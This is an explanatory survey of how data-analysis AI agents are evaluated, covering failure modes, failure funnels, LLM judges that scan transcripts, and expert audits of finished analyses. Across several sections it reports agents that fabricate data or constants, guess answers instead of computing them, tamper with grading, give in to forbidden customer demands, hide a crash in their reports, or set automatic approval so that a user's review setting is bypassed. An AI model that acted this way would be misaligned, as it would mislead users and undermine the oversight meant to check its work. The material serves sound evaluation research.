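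Despite all this, the labels are good enough for some decisions. The three agents failed on about 48% of attempts on average, and 11% to 13% of the labelled failures came from wrong data. Always finding the right tables and columns would therefore raise an agent's score by only about five or six points, while flawless implementation could add roughly 21 to 27. These figures are upper limits because a run may contain a second mistake behind the one the judge named, and they are rough because a question that an agent failed once counts as much as one it failed five times. Ma and colleagues say the labels are for comparing the modes, not for estimating exact shares. A developer could still conclude that improving the search for tables should not come first.

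### Modes from a single dataset

All five modes come from the book-review dataset. In the main runs, the three current agents each failed only one of their 15 attempts on it, so the 30 failed runs used to define the modes must come largely from other agents, presumably the five older models in the first version of the paper. At most three of the 196 runs that GPT-5 labelled came from this dataset, so at least 193 came from datasets that played no part in defining the modes.

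The source of the runs is a bigger concern than their number, because 30 runs on three questions about books are not a random sample of DAB's failures. A random sample of 30 failed runs would have a 96% chance of including at least one example of a mode that causes 10% of all failures, and a 60% chance for a mode that causes 3%. The newsletter thenewaiorder similarly describes a test of a data agent as too small to give a reliable score but large enough to reveal failure modes.

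None of the three questions needs outside knowledge, while 64 of DAB's 104 do. An agent that calculates stock volatility from unadjusted prices has used the wrong column, but its plan could also be called wrong. A failure mode for missing knowledge would be more useful to a developer than either label, because the developer can fix the problem by writing the rule down where the agent will read it.

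The damaged contract numbers fit even less well. In the book data, the identifiers differ in a regular way, and the judge is instructed to count a failed match as faulty implementation if the agent knew the identifiers needed cleaning. But according to Ma and colleagues, agents without the hint never noticed the damage to the contract numbers. No failure mode obviously covers problems the agent didn't notice, although silent errors often start with them.

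Such gaps would be easy to overlook, because almost any failure can be put down to the plan, the data or the code. Every run received a label, but for the same reason that is weak evidence that the list is complete. A better check would be to read a few failed runs from each of the other 16 datasets and let the judge answer "none of these".

### Reading the successful runs as well

For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 transcripts by hand, including those of successful runs. The transcripts come from KAMI, a benchmark by Roig's employer, the software company Kamiwaza AI. Roig drew 30 runs at random for each of three models on each of ten scenarios, which involved creating files, copying lines out of long texts, analysing CSV files (plain-text tables) and querying SQL databases. Every run used new file names and figures, so a model could not have memorised the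 answers. Roig noted patterns as they appeared and rechecked earlier transcripts for patterns first noticed in later ones.

Four kinds of failure recurred across the models:

- The agent acts before it has looked, for example by guessing the names of tables.
- The agent can't find what the task mentions and substitutes something similar.
- Irrelevant data distracts the agent. In one scenario with extra tables, a model concluded that the tables it needed were missing, although it had just retrieved a description of them.
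- The agent breaks down in longer tasks, for example by repeating the same malformed tool call until it runs out of turns.

Most of the detailed examples come from Granite 4 Small, an IBM model. In the simplest CSV scenario, it had to count customers and calculate their average age. It failed all 30 runs because it read the file and estimated the answers instead of computing them with Python. In a harder scenario, it estimated a total as 305,460 when the correct figure was 920,968. In some runs, it created database tables, filled them with a few invented rows and answered from those.

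The SQL runs contain smaller mistakes that a user would be less likely to catch. When asked how many orders were above a figure such as 24,734, Granite sometimes compared the figure with the order IDs instead of the order amounts. In other runs it filtered by a guessed abbreviation for a region, "SW", which no row contained, and reported the resulting count of zero without checking it.

Roig is the only author, so the study's four categories reflect one reader's judgement. All three models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the study's success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The descriptions of how runs go wrong should stay accurate for longer, but confirming this would require reading newer transcripts.

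Reading only the failed runs would miss problems that also occur in successful ones. Granite solved one SQL scenario in 13 of 30 runs, but even in those it first guessed the table name. It queried "orders", got an error because the table was called "enterprise_orders", and only then looked up the correct names. In a company database that also has an outdated "orders" table, the same habit would produce a wrong number without an error.

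Something similar happened when the task was to copy two numbered lines from a long text. In one successful run, Granite loaded the whole passage between the two lines and took its first and last lines. A reader of that run could have predicted that this method would fail when the task required more lines. In a later scenario with seven lines, Granite used it in six of 30 runs and failed all six because it couldn't count the lines in between.

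KAMI also tests a simple remedy for guessing table names. When Granite was instructed to look up the database structure first, its success rate on the same kind of SQL task rose from 13 out of 30 to 30 out of 30.

### Failure funnels

Labelling a failed run by its cause takes judgement, and the kappas for DAB show how far two judges can differ. A failure funnel uses simpler questions. It divides a task into yes-or-no checkpoints, in the order the agent has to pass them, and records the first one that a run fails.

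Bryan Bischof, head of AI at the venture capital firm Theory Ventures, recommends reading failed runs and naming the failures, and he ran a hackathon that shows what is missing without this method. Theory Ventures' *America's Next Top Modeler* (2025) announced the hackathon for 15 November in San Francisco as a test of whether participants could build an "objectively useful" agent. hugobowne's *Benchmarking AI Agents for Real Data Science* reports that 150 people spent about six hours using AI tools of their choice to answer business questions about a fictional company, working from tables, system logs and 750,000 PDF documents. The median score was 23 out of 65.

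In the hackathon, a program compared each submitted answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong, without using a funnel. Participants could submit as often as they liked without losing points, so many kept trying, and even the 23 may overstate how often an agent's first answer was right. Bischof considers this a design flaw. He also thinks participants got too little feedback, since a "wrong" gave them no clue about what to change.

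Apparently nobody solved one question, which required checking every PDF for a particular item and summing a number from each document that contained it. Agents tried to search the documents. According to hugobowne, the solution is to have a language model first extract the relevant fields from each PDF into a table, so that the numbers only need to be added up. A checkpoint such as "did the agent build a table with one row per document?" would have pointed participants towards this approach.

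Bischof and his colleagues developed the funnel at Hex, a company that sells data-analysis software. Hex's *I'm sorry but those are vanity evals* describes it as a replacement for a single pass-or-fail mark. For SQL questions, AI Engineer lists four stages: finding the necessary tables, choosing tables and columns that exist, running the query, and getting the correct result. The invented figures below show how 100 runs might pass through them before and after a developer improves the search for tables:

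| Runs that pass the checkpoint | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Found the necessary tables | 70 | 90 |
| Used tables and columns that exist | 65 | 84 |
| Query ran | 62 | 80 |
| Result correct | 45 | 47 |

The change makes the search work much better, but the ordinary score rises by only two points because most of the runs that no longer fail at the search now fail at the last checkpoint. A developer who looked only at the score might discard the change as useless. The next improvement should be made at the last checkpoint.

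The developer can also follow individual test cases from one version of the agent to the next and count how many moved from each checkpoint to each of the others. hugobowne calls this table a transition matrix. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, on Husain's website hamel.dev, uses the term for a table showing where runs fail within a single version. In its example, 12 runs fail between writing an SQL query and running it, and only two fail at another pair of steps, so the developer should start with the SQL.

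For data analysis, a funnel is weakest at its last step. A program can check whether a table exists and whether a query ran. But the averaging mistake, the ISBN and the search for "MALE" would all pass the first three checkpoints, and the fourth would show only that the result was wrong, so someone still has to read those runs to find out why. DAB's modes are most useful here, because they separate failures that a funnel groups together.

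Funnels also depend on the developer knowing the route to the right answer. An agent may find a correct total in a table that the developer hadn't thought of and still fail the first checkpoint. When an agent guesses and then recovers, as Granite did, its first query fails a checkpoint that a later one passes. DAB's judge avoids this second problem because it is instructed to consider only the tool calls that contributed to the final answer, and a funnel could be limited to the same calls.

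### From causes to repairs, and the limits of reading

Husain's website, hamel.dev, advises teams to build tests from the runs they read. Its *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (2025) recommends recording the whole process, including database changes and human approvals, and sorting failures by stage. The next steps in the site's *AI Evals* are to write a targeted test for each important failure mode, change the agent, and rerun the tests. Each test should be as simple as possible while still triggering the failure. For the "MALE" mistake, the test could ask how many men are in a table of two male and two female patients, which an agent with the faulty pattern would answer with four.

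A transcript shows what an agent did, but it is less reliable evidence of why. Roig suggests that Granite confused order IDs with amounts because SQL tutorials rarely filter sums of money by figures that aren't round, like 24,734. This is plausible, but reading the transcript can't confirm it. Testing it would require changing the figure to 25,000 and checking whether the mistake disappears.

The failure-mode shares also apply only to the sampled runs. A company whose users ask vague questions about undocumented tables could easily find that its most common problem is wrong data, which caused only about one in eight of DAB's labelled failures. It can start from DAB's definitions, but it has to count its own failures.

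Finally, anyone who reads only failed runs will miss mistakes that the grading doesn't catch. One of the 30 book-review runs left out the requirement of a perfect 5.0 average. DAB's scripts don't check for incorrect extra items in an answer, so a run that made the same mistake but returned a longer list could have passed and gone unread.

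## Transcript review at scale: what a score can hide

Two people could read 30 failed DAB runs closely, but a large evaluation produces thousands of transcripts, some as long as a novel. The successful runs need reading too. Evaluators therefore leave most of the reading to an LLM judge and check a sample of its work by hand.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks to build a public leaderboard, HAL. They then had GPT-5 search 1,634 of the transcripts for six kinds of behaviour, using Docent, a transcript-review tool from the non-profit research lab Transluce. These transcripts cover 36 pairings of a model with a harness on three benchmarks. CORE-Bench, the closest of the three to data analysis, gives the agent the code and data behind a published paper. The agent has to get the code running and write the requested results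 to a file. SciCode tests scientific programming, and AssistantBench tests web research.

### Failed and successful runs on CORE-Bench

For each behaviour, the team wrote a rubric, a rule that tells the judge when to flag a run. The judge flagged successful runs as well as failed ones:

| What the judge flagged on CORE-Bench | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The answer file breaks the required format | 63% | 28% |
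| The agent misuses a tool | 90% | 84% |
| The environment blocks the work, for example because a software package won't install | 40% | 11% |

Tool misuse does little to explain why runs fail, because it is almost as common in successful runs as in failed ones. But an agent that violates the format, for example by writing text where the file requires a number, may have reproduced the paper's result correctly and still failed. The figures don't show how often this happened, because the rubric covers the format but not the value.

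Blocked environments matter most for interpreting the score. Other figures in the study imply that 26% to 29% of the CORE-Bench runs succeeded, which means the success rate was about 9% for runs with a blocked environment and about 36% for all other runs. If repairing the environments raised the blocked runs to 36%, the average score would rise by roughly nine points without any change to the agents. That estimate is probably too high, since a paper whose software no longer installs may be hard to reproduce for other reasons too. Kapoor and colleagues note that a proper test would replay each run from the point of failure with the error corrected, which they couldn't afford.

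Two of the figures for successful runs are odd. The judge flagged 11% of these runs for a blocked environment, although the rubric limits that flag to problems the agent can't get past. It also flagged 28% for a faulty answer file, and it is unclear how those runs passed. The grading script may tolerate small departures from the format, or the judge may have flagged correct files.

Some of the agents that succeeded in a blocked environment may have done so without running the code. Kapoor and colleagues give several examples of agents that tried this, though not how many of them passed:

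- One agent had to report which of two scheduling programs used the most energy and which had the shortest waiting time. It couldn't run the simulations, so it named the two programs it considered most plausible.
- After an R script failed, another agent searched the script's text for the figures it needed.
- A third put made-up constants into the code and ran that.
- GPT-5 calculated values directly from the data, but with a different method from the one the task specified.

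In a company, each of these could lead to an error that nobody notices. A manager who receives the name of a scheduling program can't tell whether it came from a simulation or a guess, and a guess between two names will often be right. GPT-5's approach is the most defensible of the four, if the agent tells the user it changed the method. Agents in other evaluations have also looked up published answers or tampered with the grading.

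The study also looked at good habits. CORE-Bench runs in which the agent first searched in the wrong place and then found the right file succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 10% for other runs. This gap does not show that self-correction triples the chance of success, because the comparison group is small and unusual. The reported rates imply that nearly nine in ten runs, if not more, were flagged for self-correction, and the rest may consist largely of runs that broke down before the agent had a chance to correct anything. Agents that produced the required output files before writing their answer did only slightly better than those that didn't, at 30% against 27%.

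On AssistantBench, the judge flagged a blocked environment in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. This gap is much wider than on CORE-Bench, but most of it comes from how the AssistantBench rubric defines the flag. The rubric applies only to runs that end without a final answer, and such runs can hardly succeed.

HAL also includes ScienceAgentBench, whose data analysis and visualisation tasks are closer to what most users of data-analysis agents want. GPT-5 scored 30% on it, and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The transcript review did not cover this benchmark, so the number of failures caused by broken environments or misread instructions is unknown. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will probably install software and follow formats more reliably.

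### When the test is at fault

People who use a benchmark score usually infer from it that the agent has a certain ability, that the ability will be useful in real work, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass rate alone can't support any of these inferences, and that someone has to examine what the agents did.

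In one of their examples, the CORE-Bench grader underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because it accepted only a narrow range of values for each result. No one could have detected this from the score alone, since a correct result just outside the range counts the same as a nonsensical one.

Kirgis and colleagues' main case is the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent must help a simulated customer while following company policy. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, and for tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. They used these tasks to write a rubric, gave two LLM judges the transcripts and reference answers, and then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had reference answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

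Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents must therefore have averaged about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark. The correction may be somewhat one-sided, because a search that starts from tasks nobody solves will mostly find faults that lower scores. It wouldn't flag a task that accepts wrong answers. But there is good evidence that many tasks are broken, since another team had independently found many of the same faults.

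Kirgis and colleagues also found that although GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pushed for a refund or upgrade that the policy forbids. The comparison uses only 13 tasks, so the ratio is rough. Giving in to pressure could also matter in data analysis, where a manager who dislikes a figure may press the agent to reconsider it.

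Transcripts can also show that a score is too high. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 running τ-bench's official harness when their transcript review showed that the file of worked examples it gave each agent contained tasks from the test itself. They discarded all the results from that harness.

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports on 6,390 runs in which agents based on nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several agents gave up easily, saying in about 30% of their messages that the task was impossible with the information provided. All the agents were told to call a tool on every turn, but two did so less than half the time.

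Refusals should be rare in data analysis because few questions about sales look dangerous. Giving up and not using tools are more relevant failures. An agent that concludes too early that a table doesn't exist gives a useless answer, and one that doesn't call its tools may estimate a total instead of calculating it, as Granite did in Roig's study.

Time limits can also make a score misleading. Suppose a company tests an old and a new agent on 100 questions each:

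| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within the time limit | 90 | 70 |
| Correct | 63 | 56 |
| Correct, as a share of finished runs | 70% | 80% |

The score falls by seven points, although the new agent is right more often when it finishes. The 70 runs it finished were probably the easier ones, so its higher accuracy on them doesn't prove that it analyses data better. To find out, the company would have to rerun the unfinished questions with more time. If its users won't wait past the time limit, the lower score is the right one to use.

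Agents with similar scores can differ a lot in how they use their time. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 scores 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 34.4%, but Fable 5 produces more text and takes fewer actions. A change in the time limit could therefore favour either agent. Terminal-Bench's developers plan to adjust the time limits in their next major release.

### Building a scanner

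Most early work on transcript review appeared in blog posts and internal reports, with no standard procedure. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. The paper is by researchers from the AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the evaluation organisation METR and several other institutions. It uses the term "scanner" for any automatic method of detecting a pattern in transcripts, such as a simple text search or an LLM judge with a rubric.

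Their worked example starts from unexpectedly low scores on cybersecurity puzzles. The last column of the table applies the same steps to a mistake from data analysis, the join that counts some orders twice:

| Step | Dubois and colleagues' example | Example for a data-analysis agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Find out whether the low scores are valid | Find out why sales totals are too high |
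| 2. Prepare the transcripts | Remove empty and incomplete runs, leaving 1,247 | Keep complete runs that join tables, and add the reference answers |
| 3. Explore | Read low-scoring runs and search for words such as "sorry" | Read some runs and search for row counts |
| 4. Refine the question | How often do agents refuse? | How often does a join add rows without the agent noticing? |
| 5. Build the scanner | An LLM judge with four categories of refusal | An LLM judge with a definition of an unnoticed duplicate |
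| 6. Validate it | Compare its labels with a researcher's | Compare its labels with those of someone who has rerun the joins |
| 7. Use the results | Count refusals by model | Change the agent's instructions and run it again |

The third step showed that a text search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. In data analysis, a search for "error" would find the runs in which Python stopped but miss the silent errors.

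Much of the paper's advice on the fifth step addresses mistakes that LLM judges make. Some judges solve the task in the transcript instead of grading it, so the prompt should state where the transcript ends and what the judge has to do. Judges also sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, which is less likely if they have to cite lines from it. They may overlook details in the middle of a long transcript, so it can help to split it up. Dubois and colleagues also suggest an "other" category, which DAB's list of failure modes lacked.

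The AI Security Institute built Inspect Scout, an open-source library for running scanners, with Meridian Labs. According to the Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the library includes ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is being tested, and for attempts to use tools that aren't available. The last would be useful for data work without changes. Finding an unnoticed duplicate would require a custom scanner, and possibly more information than the transcript contains. If the agent printed only the first five rows of a joined table, the transcript contains only those rows. The harness would have to record row counts before and after each join, and then a few lines of code could do the check without an LLM judge.

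### False alarms and misses

Suppose a company runs its scanner on 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain an unnoticed duplicate:

| | Scanner flags the run | Scanner doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No duplicate | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged runs that really contain the mistake, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of runs with the mistake that the scanner flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two:

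F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Plain accuracy is 97%, but it means little when a mistake is rare, because a scanner that never flagged anything would still reach 95%.

Precision is cheap to measure, since someone only has to read the 60 flagged runs. The ten misses are hidden among the other 940. A random sample of 100 of those would contain about one miss on average, and there is a 32% chance that it would contain none. If a company knows both precision and recall, it can correct the scanner's count:

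true share = flagged share × precision / recall = 6% × 0.67 / 0.80 = 5%

HAL's figures can't be corrected this way because Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision, explaining that misses are much harder to check in long transcripts. On CORE-Bench, they checked only the rubric for agents that verify their work. All 31 flags they read were right, but with so few checks, the true precision could still be as low as about 90%. Precision was 87% for format and instruction violations on AssistantBench and 94% for a similar rubric on τ-bench. They published no check of the flag that matters most on CORE-Bench, the blocked environment, which the judge flagged in 40% of failed runs. The true share would be 35% if one flag in eight was a false alarm and the judge missed nothing, or 58% if every flag was right but the judge missed three cases in ten.

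How much misses and false alarms matter depends on the evaluator's purpose. According to Kirgis and colleagues, an evaluator looking for a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, should mainly avoid misses, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms. An evaluator who wants to know how often something happens, or whether it is associated with failure, has to limit both kinds of error.

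Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal scanner on 400 runs labelled by a single researcher. It reached an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused, and chose the correct category out of four in 99% of runs. They name GPT-5 as the scanner but attribute the F1 score to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model these results describe. After seeing the results, they widened one definition to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable, then tested the scanner on the same validation set again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the final rubric on runs that weren't used to write it, so the second test is weaker evidence than the first.

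Even if the 0.998 is accurate, it probably won't carry over to mistakes in data analysis. The paper calls refusal a relatively objective category, and most people who read a transcript would agree on whether the agent refused. But the two judges of DAB's failures reached only moderate agreement on whether an agent had a wrong plan. The open questions Dubois and colleagues list include how large a validation set should be and how transcript length affects a scanner's reliability.

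### What a judge can see

Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, a well-made benchmark wouldn't need transcript review, but they argue that nobody can foresee everything an agent will do in a long task. DAB supports their argument, because one of its hints led an agent to discard a correct answer even though its makers had checked the benchmark carefully.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. This is their reply to another objection, that only results matter, so an unexpected route to the right answer should count as a success. Their argument is particularly strong for data analysis. The agent that guessed the names of two scheduling programs might have been right, but guessing wouldn't be reliable for the next paper. A user who can't check the answer can rely only on how the agent reached it.

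The hardest objection to transcript review by LLM judges is that the judges make mistakes too, so their reports need checking as much as the original scores. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. They also think that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than paying for additional runs, but they give no measurements for either claim.

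The first claim is convincing for errors visible in the text, such as a made-up constant or a script that never ran, but much less so for silent errors. Suppose a customer table still contains closed accounts, and an agent counts every account as an active customer. If the judge also has no information about the closed accounts, it will find nothing wrong with the transcript, however carefully it reads. Giving the judge the reference answer helps, because it can then detect that the count is too high and look for the reason, but most user questions have no reference answer.

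### When the reviewer is a data-analysis agent

Instead of writing scanners, an evaluator with thousands of transcripts may ask a coding agent why the new version performs worse. The coding agent then selects runs, groups them, counts things and reports a finding, which makes it a data-analysis agent with transcripts as its data. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such agents may parse data incorrectly, make unjustified assumptions, or pick examples that support a misleading story. None of this is apparent in the final report. The agent's own transcript would show it, but the important decisions are spread across hundreds of lines and hard to find.

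Transluce's remedy, released in June 2026 as part of Docent, has the coding agent write its analysis as a series of separate steps. A query step uses a subset of SQL to select, group or count data, and always gives the same result on the same data. A reading step gives a language model the query's results and a written question. The model's claims come with citations to specific items in the material it received. A web page shows every step with its query or prompt and a table of results.

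Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the documentation for the feature, gives a complete plan with four steps:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. GPT-5.4-mini reads each transcript separately and summarises any mistakes in one or two sentences.
3. A query collects the 100 summaries into a single row.
4. GPT-5.5 reads all the summaries together and sorts them into five to ten categories.

This automates taking notes on failed runs and grouping them into failure modes. A person who reviews the plan can check several things that an ordinary report would hide. For example, the first query sorts the transcripts by identifier and takes the first 100. This is equivalent to a random sample if the identifiers are random, but if the system numbers its runs in order, the sample contains only the oldest ones. An ordinary report would say "a sample of 100 transcripts" in either case.

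The second step is harder to check. The plan shows what the smaller model wrote about each transcript, which a reviewer can compare with the transcript itself. This will expose a mistake that the model invented, but a mistake it overlooked won't appear in the summary. The prompt also doesn't include a reference answer, so an agent that reported sales of 800 instead of 600 could easily get a clean summary, and its mistake would then be missing from the categories too.

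The fourth step asks for five to ten categories, so the model will probably return at least five even if the transcripts contain only two real problems. Transluce explains elsewhere in its documentation that a step can cite only what it received directly, so the fourth step can cite only the summaries. To verify a category, a reviewer has to go to a summary first and then to the transcript.

The plan also produces categories without reliable counts. Transluce describes an extension in which a further reading step must assign each transcript to one of the categories, so that a query can count the transcripts in each. The query would count exactly, but a model would have assigned the labels, with the same kinds of false alarms and misses as any other scanner.

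Another plan in the documentation compares two models. A query finds the tasks where the newer model does worse on average, and a reading step compares one of its failed runs with successful runs by the older model. Transluce used this method to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench. For the invented company with the time limit, the same comparison could show whether the new agent's failed runs contain bad analysis or just stop too early.

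Human approval is a limited safeguard. A reading step can wait until a person has approved it, but users can turn this off in their settings. The coding agent can also set automatic approval in the script it writes, which overrides the user's setting. Even with manual approval, the reviewer approves the question before seeing any answers. The plan also covers only part of the analysis, because the agent can process results in ordinary Python between steps and may write its own summary for the user at the end. It could run three plans and report only the one with the clearest story. A reviewer would have to compare the agent's conclusions with the results tables and ask which other plans it ran.

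Analysis Plans therefore address two of Transluce's three concerns fairly well. A reviewer who knows SQL can spot a wrong filter or an unjustified assumption in a query, and a biased choice of examples is easier to notice when the whole sample is shown. But reviewers have to trust that the reading steps are right unless someone independently labels a set of transcripts. Transluce's documentation gives no accuracy figure. The nearest published evidence is HAL's precision of 87% to 100% on three rubrics, which was measured with an earlier version of Docent and a different judge, and doesn't account for cases the judge missed.

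A company could test its own reviewer by planting mistakes. It could take 100 transcripts of correct analyses, rerun 20 of the tasks with a known mistake in the code, such as a join that duplicates rows, and replace those 20 transcripts with the new ones. It would then count how many of the 20 mistakes appear in the summaries from the second step, and how many of the 80 correct runs are wrongly criticized. Deliberate mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones, so the test would probably overstate the reviewer's accuracy. But if GPT-5.4-mini found only eight of the 20, the company would know not to rely on its categories.

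## Expert audits of finished analyses: wrong cohorts and leaked data

Many mistakes in data analysis take knowledge of the field to recognise, and an LLM judge may miss them. In an expert audit, specialists read the code of a finished analysis, compare its figures with a trusted analysis of the same data, and judge whether the conclusions make sense. Audits are especially useful for runs that reach a plausible or even high-scoring result by an invalid method, because a benchmark may count those runs as successes.

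### Five stages of an eye study

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had treated the eyes between 2008 and 2020 for neovascular macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Fu, the first author of the original study, and his or her co-authors had released their data and code, so the auditors could compare the agent's results with reference values.

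That study measured vision by the number of letters a patient can read on an eye chart. It examined how long an eye takes to reach 70 letters, how long it stays there, and how long it takes to fall to 35 or fewer.

The agent received the data and a description of the columns, but not the published paper or its code. Wu and colleagues gave it three kinds of task:

- Propose two research questions from the data alone.
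- Write an analysis plan for the three outcomes, then carry it out.
- Carry out a plan that the researchers had written.

Each of the three tasks was run three times in each of three Claude products (Chat, Code and Cowork), for a total of 27 runs. Two graders, one with three years of clinical research experience and one with more than ten, rated the research questions. A researcher with six years' experience checked the results and the code, and the original analyst confirmed the findings. A clinician compared the written reports with the published paper.

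| Stage | Runs | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | 9 | 18 questions, rated on average 4.2 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty |
| Analysis plan | 9 | All nine chose the right statistical methods |
| Choice of eyes to include | 17 | Nine runs matched the reference number for the first outcome |
| Statistical analysis | 17 | Median times were nearly identical in every run, but the main effect was 7% to 15% too low in five |
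| Written report | 17 | Eight were satisfactory on all criteria, seven had a minor issue and two had serious errors |

One further run produced no output at all.

A good plan did not guarantee good code. The most detailed plan from Cowork excluded the number of injections from the statistical model, but the code included it. The vaguest plan led to one of the two runs that picked the right eyes without help. In another run, the plan treated vision as a continuous measure, but the script split it into categories and crashed. The agent fixed the script and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. Reviewers therefore need to check the code as well as the plan, though nine plans are too few to show that planning and coding are unrelated.

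### The missing 184 eyes

The reference analysis includes 5,978 eyes for the first outcome, the time until an eye reaches 70 letters. In seven of the nine runs in which the agent wrote its own plan, it included only 5,794. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to a strict inequality in the agent's code, which used "less than" or "more than" where the reference also allows "equal to".

To see how this works, suppose the rule is to include eyes that start with 70 letters or fewer:

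| Eye | Letters at the start | Code with "<= 70" | Code with "< 70" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | included | included |
| B | 69 | included | included |
| C | 70 | included | left out |
| D | 74 | left out | left out |

Both versions run without an error. The only sign of the mistake is the number of eyes, and 5,794 looks as reasonable as 5,978 to anyone who doesn't know the correct count.

The final figures don't reveal the mistake either, so a benchmark that graded them would have passed five of the runs with missing eyes. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years whether or not a run had the right eyes. The main effect is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups reach an outcome. The reference value is 1.434, so eyes that start five letters better reach 70 letters at a 43% higher rate. The five runs reported 1.075 per letter, which is 1.075⁵ = 1.436 for five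 letters. Their concordance, the share of pairs of eyes that the model puts in the right order, was 0.749, the same as the reference value.

The missing eyes were 3% of the total, and leaving them out barely changed the results. But the same mistake can be serious when many records lie exactly on the boundary. For example, if 600 of a shop's 1,000 customers have ordered once and the other 400 more than once, code that counts customers with "more than one" order instead of "at least one" returns 400 rather than 1,000.

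Repeating the analysis wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because all six Chat and Code runs made it. Claude's knowledge of the published study didn't expose it either. When the researchers asked about the study without providing any files, Claude recalled the figure of 5,978, but in the analyses it reported 5,794 and didn't comment on the difference.

A plan with explicit boundaries mostly solved the problem. Seven of the eight completed runs given the researchers' plan had the right number of eyes. But in four of the eight, the hazard ratio was 12% to 15% too low. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of injections, which the agent included in the model although the plan said to exclude it and explained why. Injections accumulate during treatment, so their number partly reflects how the eye has already responded. The injections don't fully explain the error, however, because the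 other four runs reportedly included them too and came within half a percent of the reference.

### A suspiciously good model and an unchecked assumption

One of the Cowork runs that followed the researchers' plan had a concordance of 0.867, well above the reference value of 0.749, so a user comparing models would probably have chosen it. To let variables change over time, the analysis divides each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row per interval. The agent had switched from R to Python, and its code inflated the concordance by dividing the follow-up too finely, into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949.

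In the same run, the agent also concluded that eyes with better vision at the start keep good vision for a shorter time. It called this paradoxical and wrote a confident explanation for it. The direction of the relationship was wrong because of errors in the code. An eye specialist would have been suspicious at once, but most other readers would have found the explanation plausible.

Wu and colleagues also found a mistake that a comparison with the reference could not reveal. The statistical model assumes that hazard ratios stay constant throughout follow-up. If better starting vision helps a lot in the first year but hardly at all afterwards, a single ratio describes neither period well. They tested the published model and found that several important variables, including starting vision, violate this assumption. The original code also did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient.

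None of the agent's original analyses tested the assumption, and only one mentioned it. Because the published model had the same flaw, an agent that copied its approach matched the reference values and looked correct. When the researchers told the agent to check its model, it ran the checks in 17 of 18 runs. This suggests that the agent could test the assumption but didn't do so unprompted, and that an instruction can easily fix this.

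The auditors read code most closely when a run's figures differed from the reference, so they could have missed an invalid method that happened to give the right figures. References can also be wrong, as some of τ-bench's were. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data agents on company workflows, has a task in which the agent must list accounts to remove from a platform. Of the 249 targets in the task's original answer key, 138 were couriers whom the platform had already deactivated, and agents that sensibly left them out lost points.

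The eye study covers one model, one already cleaned dataset and one published analysis. A junior researcher might well make the same boundary mistake, but the study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether the agent makes it more often than a junior researcher would.

### Data leakage

Suppose a hospital wants to predict, at admission, which patients will die during their stay. An agent receives the records of 1,000 past patients, 20 of whom died. One column shows whether staff had to resuscitate the patient:

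| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No resuscitation | 5 | 975 | 980 |

A model that flags every resuscitated patient has 75% precision and 75% recall, which is excellent for such a rare outcome. But the resuscitation column is empty at admission, so the model would flag nobody then.

In this kind of data leakage, a model relies on information that won't exist yet at the time of prediction. Testing the model on held-out records, the usual safeguard in machine learning, doesn't reveal the leak because those records also come from patients whose stay is over, so their resuscitation column is filled in too.

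*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leakage inflates the performance of such models and how often agents cause it. It used invented hospital records, 430,731 real admissions from the MIMIC-IV database, and 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals. The leaking columns included length of stay, procedures performed, and diagnoses made only after admission.

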